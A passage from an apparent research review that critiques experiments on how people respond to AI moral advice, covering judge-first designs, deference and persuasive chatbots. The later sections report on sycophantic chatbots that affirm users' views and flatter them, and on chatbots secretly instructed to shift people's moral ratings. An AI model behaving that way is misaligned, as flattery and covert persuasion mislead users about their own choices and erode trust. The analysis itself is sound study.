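The tone of the advice may have mattered more. Wolff asked ChatGPT to phrase its advice as cautious suggestions so that participants would be less inclined to resist it, whereas the earlier researchers chose transcripts with one clear recommendation. The dilemmas also differed, as did the participants, who were German students in one case and a broad sample of adults recruited online in the other.

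Wolff, much like Krügel and colleagues, argues that people take moral advice because it saves them the effort of working through a hard choice. Study 1 supports this less than Wolff claims. The results chapter reports that advice made the hardest dilemmas feel less easy, an effect that was barely significant, but the discussion reports that advice made them feel easier. One of these must be a mistake, and until somebody checks how the ratings were coded, they are poor evidence that advice makes hard choices easier.

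Study 2 tested 754 participants, across two parts, on everyday conflicts between helping someone else and suiting oneself. The human advice was supposedly the majority view in a recent survey. Without advice, a typical person chose the selfish option about 37% of the time. Selfish advice raised this to 47–50%, and altruistic advice lowered it to 27–31%.

Selfish and altruistic advice were about equally persuasive in Wolff's study, judging by the comparison with the group that received no advice. Selfish advice moved people by 9 to 12 points and altruistic advice by 7 to 11. Wolff concludes that altruistic advice had the stronger influence, because people followed it more often. But most people chose the altruistic option without any advice, so their answers would match altruistic advice more often even if it persuaded nobody.

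In Study 3, participants received advice from an AI and a human at the same time. When the two agreed, participants mostly followed their advice. When the two disagreed, participants showed no consistent preference for either and tended to follow the advice they found more helpful.

### Study 4: advice against a decision already made

Wolff's last study used a judge-first design. Its 358 participants, whose average age was 29, received course credit. Each faced four dilemmas in random order. Two were sacrificial dilemmas, the footbridge case and one labelled "Switch" in the tables. The other two were everyday conflicts about helping a neighbour and giving money to a homeless man.

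For each dilemma, participants chose one of two options and then read two sentences of advice. The software randomly varied whether the advice supported or opposed their choice and whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to an earlier participant. Advice attributed to a participant appeared with an AI-generated portrait. Participants then used a slider with one option at each end to show how likely they were to make the same decision again, and rated how helpful the advice was. Wolff counted a decision as reversed if the slider ended up on the other option's side of the midpoint.

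The switch rates below cover only the cases in which the advice opposed the first choice:

| Dilemma | Advice | Cases | Reversals | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | Rule-based (don't push) | 31 | 10 | 32.3% |
| Footbridge | Utilitarian (push) | 103 | 5 | 4.9% |
| Switch | Rule-based | 52 | 7 | 13.5% |
| Switch | Utilitarian | 91 | 12 | 13.2% |
| Neighbour | Altruistic | 48 | 17 | 35.4% |
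| Neighbour | Selfish | 97 | 11 | 11.3% |
| Homeless man | Altruistic | 57 | 14 | 24.6% |
| Homeless man | Selfish | 90 | 9 | 10.0% |
| All | | 569 | 85 | 14.9% |

Reversal rates varied widely across groups, from 4.9% to 35.4%, partly because some groups were small. The pooled rates are steadier. People reversed 51 of 292 everyday decisions (17.5%) and 34 of 277 sacrificial ones (12.3%).

Advice labelled as human reversed 49 of 294 decisions (16.7%) and advice labelled as AI reversed 36 of 275 (13.1%). The difference is not significant, and Wolff treats the two as equally influential. But if the answers are treated as independent, the data are compatible with anything from a 2-percentage-point advantage for the AI label to a 9-point advantage for the human label, so the study doesn't rule out an effect of the label.

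Some of the 85 reversals would have happened without the opposing advice. Study 4 had no group that reconsidered without advice, so the closest comparison is people whose advice supported their first choice. In Wolff's model of the everyday dilemmas, a typical person abandoned a selfish choice an estimated 24% of the time after opposing advice and 7% after supporting advice. For altruistic choices, the estimates are 5% and 3%. The overall 15% is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on the share of decisions that the opposing advice reversed.

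The slider adds some uncertainty, because a small movement across the midpoint counts as a reversal and a large one that stops short of it does not. About a quarter of the data is also missing. Wolff's main models used 1,086 answers, but 358 people answering four dilemmas each would have given 1,432.

### Whether altruistic and rule-based advice pull harder

Advice to be altruistic or follow a moral rule reversed 48 of the 188 decisions that opposed it (26%). Advice to be selfish or sacrifice someone for the greater good reversed 37 of 381 (10%). Wolff's explanation is that people want to see themselves as decent, so advice that matches widely shared norms gives them a respectable reason to change their decision, while advice against those norms is easy to dismiss.

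This is plausible, and Study 1, which had a group without advice, supports it for rule-based advice. But in Study 4, the advantage of rule-based advice comes entirely from the footbridge dilemma. In the Switch dilemma, the two kinds of advice did about equally well, at 13.5% and 13.2%. The footbridge figure is based on only 10 reversals among 31 people, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 19% to 50%.

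It is also unclear what story the Switch participants read. The name suggests the case of diverting a trolley onto another track, but the dissertation's text calls the same dilemma "Sacrifice". About 64% of the people in the table first chose the rule-based option, whereas most people in BIT's survey approved of diverting the train.

A second problem is that, in all four dilemmas, the choice that rule-based or altruistic advice opposed was the less popular one, and less popular choices are more likely to include slips. Suppose that 130 people face the footbridge dilemma. On reflection, 110 would refuse to push and 20 would push, but each person has a 10% chance of hastily picking the option they would reject on reflection. Then 29 people choose to push, 11 of them by mistake, and 101 refuse, 2 of them by mistake. If everyone thinks again, 38% of the first group and 2% of the second reverse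 their choice. These rates are close to the 32% and 5% in Wolff's table, although nobody in this example received any advice.

In the everyday dilemmas, people who had chosen selfishly reversed somewhat more often than others even after supporting advice (7% against 3%), as expected if some were correcting slips. But they reversed much more often after opposing advice (24%), so slips don't seem to account for the whole difference, unless supporting advice also discouraged people from correcting them. A group that answered twice with no advice would settle this.

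### Why the counts are safer than the model

For the sacrificial dilemmas, the estimates from Wolff's statistical model are far below the observed rates. The model estimates a 0.3% chance that people would abandon a utilitarian choice after opposing advice, but they did so in 17 of 83 cases (about 20%). For rule-based choices, it estimates 0.01%, but the observed rate was 17 of 194 (about 9%).

The model assumes that each person has their own tendency to switch, and estimates how widely these tendencies vary. Each participant faced only two sacrificial dilemmas, and most never switched. With so little data, the model probably fitted the results by treating most people as almost certain to stay and a few as very likely to switch. Its predictions then describe the median person, who almost never switches, and are a poor guide to how many people switched.

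In one of the model's estimates, the odds of abandoning a utilitarian choice after opposing advice were 239 times the odds of abandoning a rule-based choice after supporting advice. Wolff recognises that this number reflects how rarely people switched, not a large change in behaviour. Even so, in the discussion Wolff describes people who made rule-based choices as almost completely resistant to utilitarian advice. This fits the footbridge dilemma, but in the Switch dilemma 12 of 91 people changed their choice.

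The counts also have weaknesses, since they include some people more than once and don't subtract the reversals that would have happened without opposing advice. But anyone can check them, and they don't depend on assumptions about tendencies that can't be inferred from two answers per person.

Wolff also reports that people moved towards the advice on the slider even when they didn't change sides. If so, counting reversals would miss much of the influence, but the analysis can't show that people moved in this way. It includes only cases in which the advice opposed the first choice, so everyone who received altruistic advice had started out selfish, and vice versa. The large difference Wolff found between the two groups could simply reflect where they began.

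In the everyday dilemmas, people on average stayed on their own side. On a scale of about 100 points, with higher numbers meaning more selfish, people who started out selfish and received altruistic advice ended up at about 65, while those who started out altruistic and received selfish advice ended up at about 20. The people who started out selfish finished closer to the middle, but they may have moved further or been less sure to begin with. Participants recorded their first judgment as a choice between two options and their second on a slider, so nobody can calculate how far they moved. If Wolff had used the slider both times, the study could have reported the weight of advice.

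The finding about helpfulness has a similar weakness. Wolff tested several influences together, including the adviser's label and personality measures such as wisdom, and only the rated helpfulness of the advice predicted whether people followed it. Wolff concludes that moral advice persuades people because it seems helpful. But participants rated the advice at the same stage as they gave their second answer, so those who had changed their minds may have called it helpful because they had followed it. Krügel and colleagues offer the same explanation for their plausibility ratings.

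### Why these experiments can't show what judging first does

The footbridge dilemma appears in both sets of experiments. In the 2025 experiment, at least 70% of participants approved of pushing after advice to push. In Wolff's Study 4, only 5 of 103 people who had refused to push changed their minds. This difference does not by itself show that deciding first protects people from an AI's advice.

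The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the 70% includes people who would have approved of pushing without any advice, whereas the 103 had all just refused. The participants, the wording and the form of the final answer also differed. Wolff's own Study 1 counts against the conclusion too, because people read the advice before deciding and utilitarian advice still moved hardly anyone. Wolff's participants, dilemmas or cautious wording seem to have made utilitarian advice weak, regardless of when people read it.

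Comparing Wolff's studies with each other avoids some of these problems, but not enough. Study 1 asked for a single choice, while Study 4 asked for a choice followed by a slider, and the two studies used mostly different dilemmas. It is also unclear whether people in Study 2 received advice before or after making a first decision. The procedure section describes a first decision followed by advice, but the concluding chapter counts Study 2 among the studies in which advice came first. The published analysis compares final choices with those of the group that had no advice, and does not report whether people changed a first answer.

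Wolff argues that advice can still sway people after they have decided, and the raw reversals are some evidence for that. Wolff does not claim that deciding first protects people. Wolff also notes that research on AI moral advice has mostly presented the advice first, and cites work outside morality in which people gave less weight to advice that came after a decision. However, the studies of mock trials and X-rays show that the order does not always matter.

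To isolate the effect of judging first, researchers would have to randomise the order and direction of the advice, with the same dilemma and wording for everyone. Suppose the dilemma is whether the daughter should move her father. In the advice-first groups, 75% favour the move after reading advice for it and 25% after reading advice against it, a gap of 50 points. In the judge-first groups, 60% and 35% favour it in their final answers, a gap of 25 points. Judging first would have halved the influence of the advice.

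Such an experiment would have to be large. With four groups and answers split fairly evenly, the standard error of the difference between the two gaps is about 1/√n, where n is the number of people in each group. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference would require about 780 people per group, or 3,100 in total. By the same standard, the 1,269 people in the 2025 footbridge experiment would have been enough to detect a difference of about 16 points. Wolff's 358 participants, answering one dilemma each, would have been enough to detect only a difference of about 30 points.

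## Whether a first moral judgment withstands argument and conversation

Wolff's participants read two sentences of advice after deciding, and when the advice opposed their choice, they reversed it about 15% of the time. Other researchers have put first moral judgments under more pressure, using long counterarguments, chats with a live model, and an adviser people had worked with for three months. About a third of people reversed their judgment after ChatGPT argued against it, nearly half of a group of military cadets shifted after advice from a robot or a human, and ratings that changed during five-minute chats were still different two weeks later. The only experiment that found no clear effect used real money and a chatbot that had not been told to persuade anyone.

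People who hear a good argument ought to revise their judgment, so these figures don't show that anything went wrong. Whether something did depends on why people revised their judgments, which is much harder to measure.

### Convinced or deferring

The weight of advice doesn't show whether people found the reasons convincing or simply deferred to the adviser. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to separate the two. Most people who believe that matter has more than four phases are deferring to physicists. But if a friend tells someone buying a bike for a flat ride to work that a downhill mountain bike would be slow and uncomfortable, her reason can convince him because he can see that it is right, even if she knows little about bikes. People often do a bit of both.

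Deferring to a physicist about physics is sensible, but philosophers are more wary of moral deference, which means adopting a moral view because someone else holds it, without grasping the reasons for it. They object that it stunts people's moral growth and makes their views less their own. Some defenders of AI moral advisers care more about outcomes and see deferring to a better judge as an improvement. But users would first have to know that the AI is the better judge, and nobody can check its moral verdicts against the right answers as they can check a physicist's predictions against what happens.

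Landes and colleagues tested for deference in two ways. If people defer to advisers they think well of, the same advice should sway them less when it comes from an adviser they think badly of. If they defer to the recommendation itself, it should sway them just as much without reasons.

### Changing the adviser

In their first study, 189 British participants read advice on six everyday dilemmas without making a first judgment. One dilemma was whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the promised $200 or to a stranger online for $300. Each came with four sentences arguing for the altruistic or the selfish option. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants thought it came from Frederick Shields, an invented philosopher with a PhD. On a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic, the answers of people who read altruistic advice differed from those of people who read selfish advice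 by 13 points under one label and 15 under the other. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI, but his advice was no more persuasive.

*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, found that people trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones but still shifted their judgments towards the AI's advice.

An adviser's name alone is a weak reason to trust or distrust its advice, so the second study let people try the adviser out. Its 490 participants first rated the laptop dilemma or one about a used car. They then asked a chatbot called AdviceAI two questions of their own and read its advice on another dilemma. AdviceAI was GPT-4o with secret instructions to be either useful or useless. When one person asked the useless version how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, it suggested daily interpretive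 dance sessions and at least three varieties of potted plant.

Finally, the original dilemma came back with advice from AdviceAI, and people rated it again. The researchers had taken this advice from the first study, so everyone who received advice in the same direction on the same dilemma read the same words. Participants had chatted with a live model, but they couldn't argue with it about the question that counted. The following averages come from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model:

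| Movement on the 100-point scale | After a useful chatbot | After a useless chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic advice | 6 points more altruistic | 11 points more altruistic |
| Selfish advice | 18 points more selfish | 18 points more selfish |

The chatbot's record made no significant difference. Landes and colleagues conclude that people were responding to the advice, not to their opinion of the adviser. Another of their results slightly weakens this conclusion. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the useless chatbot's quality at −33 after their two questions, but at about 1 after reading its sensible advice on the dilemma. That one paragraph seems to have greatly improved their opinion of it, so they may not have distrusted it much when they gave their second answer.

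The paper reports an average change of 18.5 points, but this counts movement in either direction. The net movement towards the advice was about 13 points. The researchers chose these two dilemmas because advice had worked on them in the first study. In that study, advice that people thought came from an AI had a significant effect in only three of the six dilemmas, so advice on a typical everyday dilemma would probably move people less.

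### Changing the reasons

The third study kept the useful chatbot and varied the reasons it gave for its advice. All 663 participants rated a dilemma, tried out AdviceAI, and then read advice to take the selfish option. One group read the sensible reasons from the earlier studies. Another read a recommendation without reasons, padded to the same length with a neutral summary of the dilemma. The last group read absurd reasons, for example that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated if they sell for only $200.

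The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. The published averages imply that sensible reasons moved them about 10 points, which was not significantly more. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points in the altruistic direction. The researchers had not predicted this and advise caution about it.

Landes and colleagues infer from this that people apply a "seems good enough" test, in which they check the advice for obvious faults and, if they find none, go along with it because the AI recommended it. Krügel and colleagues' footbridge experiment, in which removing ChatGPT's reasons made no significant difference, is consistent with this.

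The evidence for deference is suggestive, but it has gaps. One is that the statistics don't rule out an effect of reasons. Calculations from the published results indicate that the sensible reasons could have added anywhere from 0 to about 7 points, and 7 points would have doubled the effect of the bare recommendation.

The bare recommendation may also have led some people to think of reasons for it and change their answers because of them, although the chatbot gave none. The neutral summary that came with it mentioned that the laptop could sell for $300 online, which is an obvious reason to sell it there. The sensible reasons were also familiar, such as that the extra money would be useful and the uncle would probably understand, so many people may have weighed them before their first answer.

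No group rated the dilemma twice without advice in between, so some people may have become less generous to the uncle in the dilemma simply by thinking about him again. The group that read absurd reasons became more generous, which counts against a strong drift, but that group was reacting to ridiculous reasons.

### Arguing against the person's answer

The advice in these studies did not depend on people's first answers, but in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) used those answers to choose the argument. They invited 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 to a session at Kobe University in Japan. Each person read the switch and footbridge dilemmas aloud and rated the sacrifice from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate). An experimenter then reminded them of their answer and played a recording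 of ChatGPT writing a case against it from five perspectives. Participants read this case aloud and rated the dilemma again.

In the switch dilemma, 42 of 130 people (32.31%) reversed their judgment, and in the footbridge dilemma, 48 of 130 (36.92%) did. The difference was not significant, although the researchers had expected people to hold on to their more emotional judgments about pushing a man off a bridge.

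| Share who reversed | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23% | 39% |
| Footbridge | 32% | 41% |

The gap between the age groups narrowly missed significance, though older adults moved significantly further along the scale in the switch dilemma. They had been more confident than younger adults in their first answers. In the footbridge dilemma, older adults who reversed scored lower on average than those who didn't on all ten parts of an intelligence test, significantly so on nine. Only nine of the 74 older adults had used a language model before, compared with 47 of the 56 younger ones, so the researchers can't fully separate the effects of age from those of novelty.

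Neither general trust in AI nor experience with it predicted who reversed. This agrees with Landes and colleagues that opinions about the adviser matter less than one might expect. People reversed more often when they found the dilemma difficult and, in the switch dilemma, when they were less confident in their first answer. This is roughly sensible, since uncertainty is a good reason to listen to advice, but the measure may explain part of the pattern. A move from 3 (somewhat inappropriate) to 4 (somewhat appropriate) counts as a reversal, and people who are unsure probably start near the middle, where a single step is enough.

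These rates are more than twice the 15% in Wolff's study, but neither figure excludes people who would have changed their minds anyway. Tamura and colleagues had no group that reconsidered without an argument, and none that heard the same argument from a person. Their procedure may also have suggested that the first answer was wrong, because an experimenter in the room repeated it and then played a rebuttal. Afterwards, the researchers assured participants that the AI had not determined their judgment to be incorrect. They acknowledge that they can't tell from this design whether people revised their beliefs for good reasons or merely conformed.

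### The same adviser changes its mind

If people are weighing arguments, the order in which they hear them shouldn't matter much. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) comes close to testing this. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked through command exercises with an assistant that gathered intelligence and checked targets. The assistant was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced a hypothetical wartime choice with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers and sparing all the civilians to the reverse. Sacrificing the civilians would result in the fewest deaths.

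The cadets first answered by themselves. Their assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, and they answered again. It then advised them to minimise civilian deaths, and they answered a third time.

After being advised to minimise total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer, mostly in the direction of the advice. Cadets changed their answers at almost the same rate with the robot (20 of 41) as with the human (10 of 21), but with groups this small, the true rates could differ by about 25 percentage points either way. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed again.

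The paper reports that 16 of the 30 cadets returned to their original answer and that the other 14 adopted a lasting change. This makes the effect of the advice to minimise total deaths sound more durable than it was. In the whole group, only one cadet ended up accepting more civilian deaths than at the start, while 19 ended up accepting fewer. So at least 13 of the 14 had moved past their original answer towards the assistant's latest advice, rather than keeping to its first advice.

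The cadets seem to have deferred to whatever the assistant said last, but there is another possible explanation. Most of them had leaned towards protecting civilians from the start, so the later advice also gave them a reason to return to their original view. Every cadet heard the two recommendations in the same order, and reversing it for half of them could have separated the effect of the latest advice from that of the cadets' own views. A group that answered three times without advice would have shown how much the answers vary by themselves. Because every cadet knew the assistant well, the study also can't show whether three months of familiarity made its advice more persuasive.

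The cadets explained their answers after each piece of advice. After the assistant changed its recommendation, the share of cadets who mentioned saving the most lives fell from 49% to 22%, and the share who mentioned protecting civilians rose from 33% to 57%. At each stage, no more than 8% of the explanations said that the cadet was just following the assistant. The paper treats this as evidence against unthinking obedience. But the reasons changed along with the advice, within one sitting, which would also happen if cadets accepted a recommendation and then came up with reasons for it.

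### A chatbot that knows the first answer

In these experiments, the researchers decided what the adviser would say before the session began. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, participants instead talked with a live chatbot. They rated the immorality of acts such as a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). The chatbot was told to make people more lenient if their rating was above 5 and stricter if it was below 5. At exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. The participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, spoke to the chatbot for five minutes about each of four acts, and it replied in writing.

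For another four acts, participants talked to a chatbot about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Of the 53, 47 rated all eight acts again 14 to 16 days later.

| Average immorality rating | Before the chat | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
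| Chat about an unrelated topic (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The changes therefore lasted at least two weeks. The paper describes them as growing stronger over that time, but the ratings given straight after the chats did not differ significantly from those given two weeks later. The paper contrasts this lasting effect with earlier research in which conformity to others' opinions faded within about three days.

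The cause of the change in ratings is less certain than the paper suggests, because the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and ratings tend to drift there anyway. Someone whose settled view of an act is 6 might rate it 8 on a harsh day and 6 two weeks later. This regression to the mean would last, because the first rating was the unusual one. Ratings in the comparison condition averaged close to the middle, where upward and downward drifts cancel out. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out this explanation.

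Another problem is that people discussed the act with the persuasive chatbot but not with the neutral one. Any conversation that brought up both sides might soften an extreme rating, even if the chatbot was not instructed to persuade. To test whether the chatbot could steer people, the researchers would have to choose the direction of persuasion at random, so that the chatbot sometimes pushed a person who had answered 7 towards 9.

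Still, the experiment identifies a risk in judge-first designs. The initial rating is meant to help users hold on to their own view, but here it determined which way the chatbot pushed them. A manipulator who wanted everyone to reach the same conclusion would not need these ratings, but could use them to identify who still needed persuading.

### Conversations that left donations unchanged

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. One group discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, another discussed it with a fellow participant, and a third received no advice. Both groups with an adviser first stated a non-binding preference.

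Final donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, but none of the differences were significant. In the published analysis, people's first preferences accounted for roughly two thirds of the variation in their final donations. Most people seem to have kept their first judgments after the conversation, unlike the cadets.

This is the best evidence that a conversation with an AI need not change what people do, but it has limits. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with the AI lowering donations by about £10, a third of the average donation, or raising them by £1, compared with no advice. The average could also stay the same if the AI led some people to give more and others to give less. The group without advice decided straight away, while the others stated a preference first, so any difference between them might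 come from the chat, the early preference or both.

Maier and colleagues also gave their advisers a different task, telling them about the decision without asking them to argue for anything. ChatGPT affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. When advisers named an amount, the averages were almost the same, about £37 for the AI and £36 for the people. People have little reason to change a plan when a chatbot mostly agrees with it.

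Participants nevertheless rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the human advice (5.0 against 3.5) and said it had changed their minds more. In the Hong Kong experiment, people rated the persuasive chatbot as no more convincing than the one that talked about pets. Such ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether people changed their minds, because they can overstate or understate the effect.

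### Tests that could separate reasons from deference

Asking people why they changed their minds is the simplest method, but it looks unreliable. In Landes and colleagues' third study, participants mostly said that the AI had not affected their answer, and rejected the idea that its recommendation alone was a reason to change. Yet a recommendation without reasons changed people's answers about as much as one with reasons.

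Researchers could instead discredit the adviser. After the advice has changed participants' judgments, they could tell half of them that the software picked its recommendation at random. Participants who had simply deferred should move back, since they have lost their only reason for the new view, while those who had grasped an argument should keep the new view because the argument is as good as it was before.

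New cases offer another test. A person who now thinks she should keep her promise to sell her uncle the laptop, because promises matter more than $100, ought to apply the same reasoning to a promise about a car. None of these studies included such a case after the advice. The Hong Kong experiment came closest, by also asking people how severely each wrongdoer should be punished. People convinced by a chatbot that an act was less wrong might be expected to want a lighter punishment, but those it pushed towards leniency did not significantly change their punishment ratings. This might mean that the new moral ratings were shallow. However, people may also have separate reasons for punishing, and the chatbot had argued only about how wrong the act was.

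A judge-first design could help by collecting a reason along with the rating. The cadets wrote explanations only after receiving advice, so nobody can tell which of their reasons were new. The daughter might first write that her father would lose his neighbours, and later add that nobody would hear him fall at night. Comparing the two notes would show what she took from the conversation, but not whether she understands it or is repeating the chatbot. To find out, someone would have to ask her a question the chatbot had not already answered, such as whether an alarm around his neck would change her mind.

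## What happens when users tell the chatbot their own view

In most experiments on judge-first designs, the researchers write the advice beforehand, so it can't respond to the person's first judgment. In an ordinary chat, people usually include their view in the question. There is good evidence that chatbots tend to agree with their users, a tendency called sycophancy, and that people who get this support feel more in the right than people who get a critical reply. Someone who has carefully made up her mind first may therefore get her own opinion back and mistake it for a second opinion. There is much less evidence on how to prevent sycophancy.

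### How a view comes back as advice

Suppose the daughter thinks about her father for a week, decides he should probably stay, and marks 30 on the scale. She then asks a chatbot, "Dad has fallen twice, but I think he should stay in his house because he would lose his neighbours. Am I right?"

Her message gives the chatbot her verdict along with the facts. She mentions the neighbours, who persuaded her, but leaves out the nights when nobody would hear him fall. The language model behind the chatbot composes its reply from everything in the message, so her opinion can shape the answer. Companies also train models partly on people's ratings of replies, and Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that this can encourage models to put agreement ahead of accuracy. The reply may then praise her concern for his friendships and explain her reason better than she did. To her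 this feels like a second opinion in favour of staying, although it started from her own.

How much she should learn from the agreement depends on how likely the chatbot was to agree anyway. Suppose she is 60% confident that she would still want him to stay after considering everything that matters. A sensible friend who hasn't heard her view would recommend staying 80% of the time if that is where full reflection would lead her, and 20% of the time if it isn't. If the friend recommends staying, her confidence should rise to 86%:

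(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.86

A chatbot that has read her view might agree 95% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second. Its agreement is worth much less:

(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.67

If she trusts the chatbot's agreement as she would trust the friend's, she will be 86% confident when she should be 67% confident. The chatbot would disagree with her less often than the friend would, but its disagreement should lower her confidence further, to 20% rather than 27%.

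The usual measures, weight of advice and switch rate, miss this problem because neither applies when the advice matches the user's initial answer. She may keep the same answer but become much surer of it and stop asking other people. An effect like this could have occurred in Maier and colleagues' lottery experiment, where ChatGPT affirmed most people's plans and donations did not change.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

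Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. Voters had blamed the writer in every post, but the models cleared the writer in 51% of them.

The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a case from the study in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang their trash on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors are expected to take their trash home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

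Reddit voters can be wrong about who is to blame, and because the researchers chose only posts where voters blamed the writer, any disagreement with the voters would look like leniency. A stronger test gives a model each side of the same conflict separately. According to *When the market asks no price*, models tested this way on the ELEPHANT benchmark affirmed both sides in 48% of cases. If the daughter and a brother who wants their father to move each asked the same chatbot, it might tell both of them they were right.

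Cheng, Lee and colleagues also ran two experiments on how this affects people. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit voters had blamed the writer, and read an AI reply that either supported the writer or agreed with the voters. In the second, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a live chatbot. The researchers had modified the chatbot to be either sycophantic or not. People then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The published differences and percentages imply roughly these averages:

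| Average rating from 1 to 7 | Non-sycophantic AI | Sycophantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict: being in the right | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Imagined conflict: willingness to repair | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Own conflict: being in the right | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Own conflict: willingness to repair | 4.9 | 4.4 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, but all four differences were statistically significant. People also rated the sycophantic AI's replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The "dependence" in the title refers to this willingness to return, since the experiments didn't follow people over time. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people in total and find that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

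These two experiments compared one chatbot with another and had no group without AI. The gaps between groups could therefore come from the sycophantic chatbot making people surer, the other chatbot making them doubt themselves, or both. Participants in the live experiment also gave no rating before the chat, so it can't show how much anyone's rating changed.

In an exploratory analysis, sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view, which may explain how they supported users. In the daughter's case, the chatbot might write warmly about how hard she has tried and say very little about what her father wants.

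### Whether stating a view changes the verdict

These results don't show whether a user's stated opinion matters. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested this by adding such opinions to real dilemmas. They took 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 11 altered versions of each, keeping the conflict the same. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then decided who was at fault, giving 129,156 verdicts on the altered posts.

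| Change to the post | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Trivial edits, such as a remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| Adding "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 9.1% |
| Adding "I feel like I messed up here" | 10.5% |
| Adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | 11.0% |
| Adding "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 11.6% |
| Retelling it in the first person, without Reddit's jargon | 21.3% |
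| Retelling it in the third person | 27.3% |

The wording of the added statements varied from post to post. The models also failed to give the same verdict three times in a row on 8.3% of the unaltered posts. Adding a statement that the narrator felt justified changed only about 3.5 more verdicts per hundred than trivial edits did.

The statement also tended to backfire, raising the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody when he asked whether he was wrong, but three blamed him when the post ended with a claim that he had done nothing wrong.

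Van Nuenen and Sachdeva think the models treat a narrator's attempt to defend their actions as a reason to doubt them. But the edits sometimes removed details too. In one example, the edit that added the narrator's claim to be justified deleted the sentence "I felt bad for blowing up." Someone who shows no remorse may deserve more blame, so some of the new verdicts could be reasonable.

The models in this part of the study were told to act as a judge and choose from a fixed set of verdicts. People don't normally use chatbots that way, so the apparent good news for users who state their view may not apply to ordinary use. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore also gave the models 1,200 of the original and altered posts with no instructions, and used another model to sort the free-form replies into the same categories. Without instructions, the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone fell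 from 38% to 9%. The models switched from blaming the narrator to clearing them in 775 verdicts, and from clearing to blaming in 100.

Part of this drop may come from the sorting, because the sorting model classed more replies as having no verdict than human raters did. Still, the gap between instructed and free-form answers was similar for all the altered versions, whatever the narrator had said about being right. The narrator's stated opinion seems to matter less than the setting, in which someone tells her side of a story to a chatbot that hasn't been asked to judge. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

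### What people ask chatbots to decide

Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied how often people ask a chatbot to make personal judgments for them. They count a message as oracle use if the user asks the AI to supply an interpretation, a verdict, a decision or a finished text on a personal matter. For example, "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?" counts, but "What perspectives might different people have on setting this boundary?" doesn't, because it leaves the verdict to the user.

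In two public collections of chats, more than 90% of the questions about understanding people or judging right and wrong were oracle use. The researchers also collected labels from 52 volunteers for 140,834 of their own messages, sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The proportion of oracle use rose steadily, most clearly in requests to make decisions and interpret situations. The researchers had selected regular users who used AI for personal matters, so the trend may not hold for everyone.

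Only 12 of the 52 volunteers correctly named the kind of request they made most often to chatbots, and the group tended to underestimate its oracle use. When asked how they would like an AI to answer personal questions, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, 24 wanted an equal balance of help and direction, and only six leaned towards being told what to do.

Recording a view first doesn't stop people from asking for a verdict. In one experiment, 520 people marked which way they were leaning on a real decision, then discussed it with an AI. Some knew it was an AI, while others thought it was another participant. In the first group, 65% asked for a verdict at least once (an "oracle request"), compared with 51% in the second. Everyone marked a view first, so the experiment can't show whether doing so reduced these requests.

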